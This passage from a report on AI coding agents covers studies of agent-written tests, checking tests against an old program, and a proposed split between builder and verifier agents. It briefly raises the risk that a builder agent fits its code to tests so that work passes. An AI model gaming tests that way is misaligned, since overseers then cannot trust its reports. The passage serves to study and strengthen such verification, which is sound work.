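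Models that saw the description alongside the code caught only 1.9 points more faults than models that saw the code alone. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or a second check didn't close the gap either. The gap didn't show in coverage, since the tests ran more than 95% of the code's lines either way.

The tests written from the description alone caught more faults than the others, even though in many cases they reached the faulty behavior less often. Their advantage therefore probably came from the expected results, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not check these directly. The model may also have misread the description the same way twice, and the experiment can't show how many faults the new conversations missed for that reason. The models were small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates may not apply to the strongest agents.

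### Using the old program to check new tests

An agent that must preserve old behavior can check its tests by running them on the old program, which an agent building something new can't do. The old `fee` returns 0 for an order of exactly 50, so the agent's test fails on the old program and exposes the misunderstanding. The safest time to write and run such tests is before the change, when there is no new code to copy.

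Tests written later can still benefit from this check. Charoosaei and colleagues had a model write tests for pull requests with planted faults, then compared the faulty behavior those tests accepted with the program before the pull request. In 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the old program hadn't behaved that way. Running the tests on the old version would therefore expose most such mistakes, but tests of intended changes would fail there too, and someone would have to tell the two apart. A new test that expects an error is a warning sign. Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the tests that required a planted fault expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of those that exposed one.

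An agent can run the old program to correct a wrong expected result, but it still has to work out which inputs to try. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues let Sol run the correct program while writing its tests. The share of tests that wrongly rejected the program fell from 5.6% to 1.6%, but the mutation score only rose from 37.7% to 38.1%, so the tests still missed nearly as much behavior.

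### Separating the builder from the verifier

Sion and April propose that the agent that builds a program should never be the one that certifies it. Their procedure works like this:

1. Before anyone writes code, a person approves a "Verification Contract". It lists what must be demonstrated, such as that no user can ever retrieve another user's documents, and what evidence is needed.
2. A separate agent, the verifier, writes tests from the specification without seeing the code. Nobody may change these tests afterwards.
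3. The verifier then reads the code and adds tests, for example to kill surviving mutants.
4. If a test fails, the builder receives the input and the wrong result but not the test, so that it can't fit its code to the tests.
5. A report lists what the verifier has confirmed, what failed and what remains unchecked, and a person decides whether to release the program.

Their experiment with three small services tested the separate verifier, but not the contract or the report. The tests that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote while building the services caught about 85% of the planted faults. The same model, working as a verifier in a new conversation, caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5 did no better as the verifier than the builder's own tests, so using a verifier from another company did not help here. This is only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task.

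The experiment didn't measure shared misunderstandings, because Claude built all the services correctly. Claude's tests missed faults because they were incomplete. The verifier was more useful for finding unclear requirements. When it worked from the specification alone, it usually raised at least one question about the specification. Some of these questions were about points that the researchers had deliberately left open, which the builder never raised.

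Independent tests also cause false alarms. Only 0.7% of the tests from the Claude verifier that followed both steps rejected correct behavior, but in 8 of 15 runs at least one of its tests would have blocked a correct program. The researchers first counted 14 such runs because their test runner couldn't run certain tests and reported them as failures. They discovered this only after a builder refused to change its code and explained that the tests were being called without their arguments.
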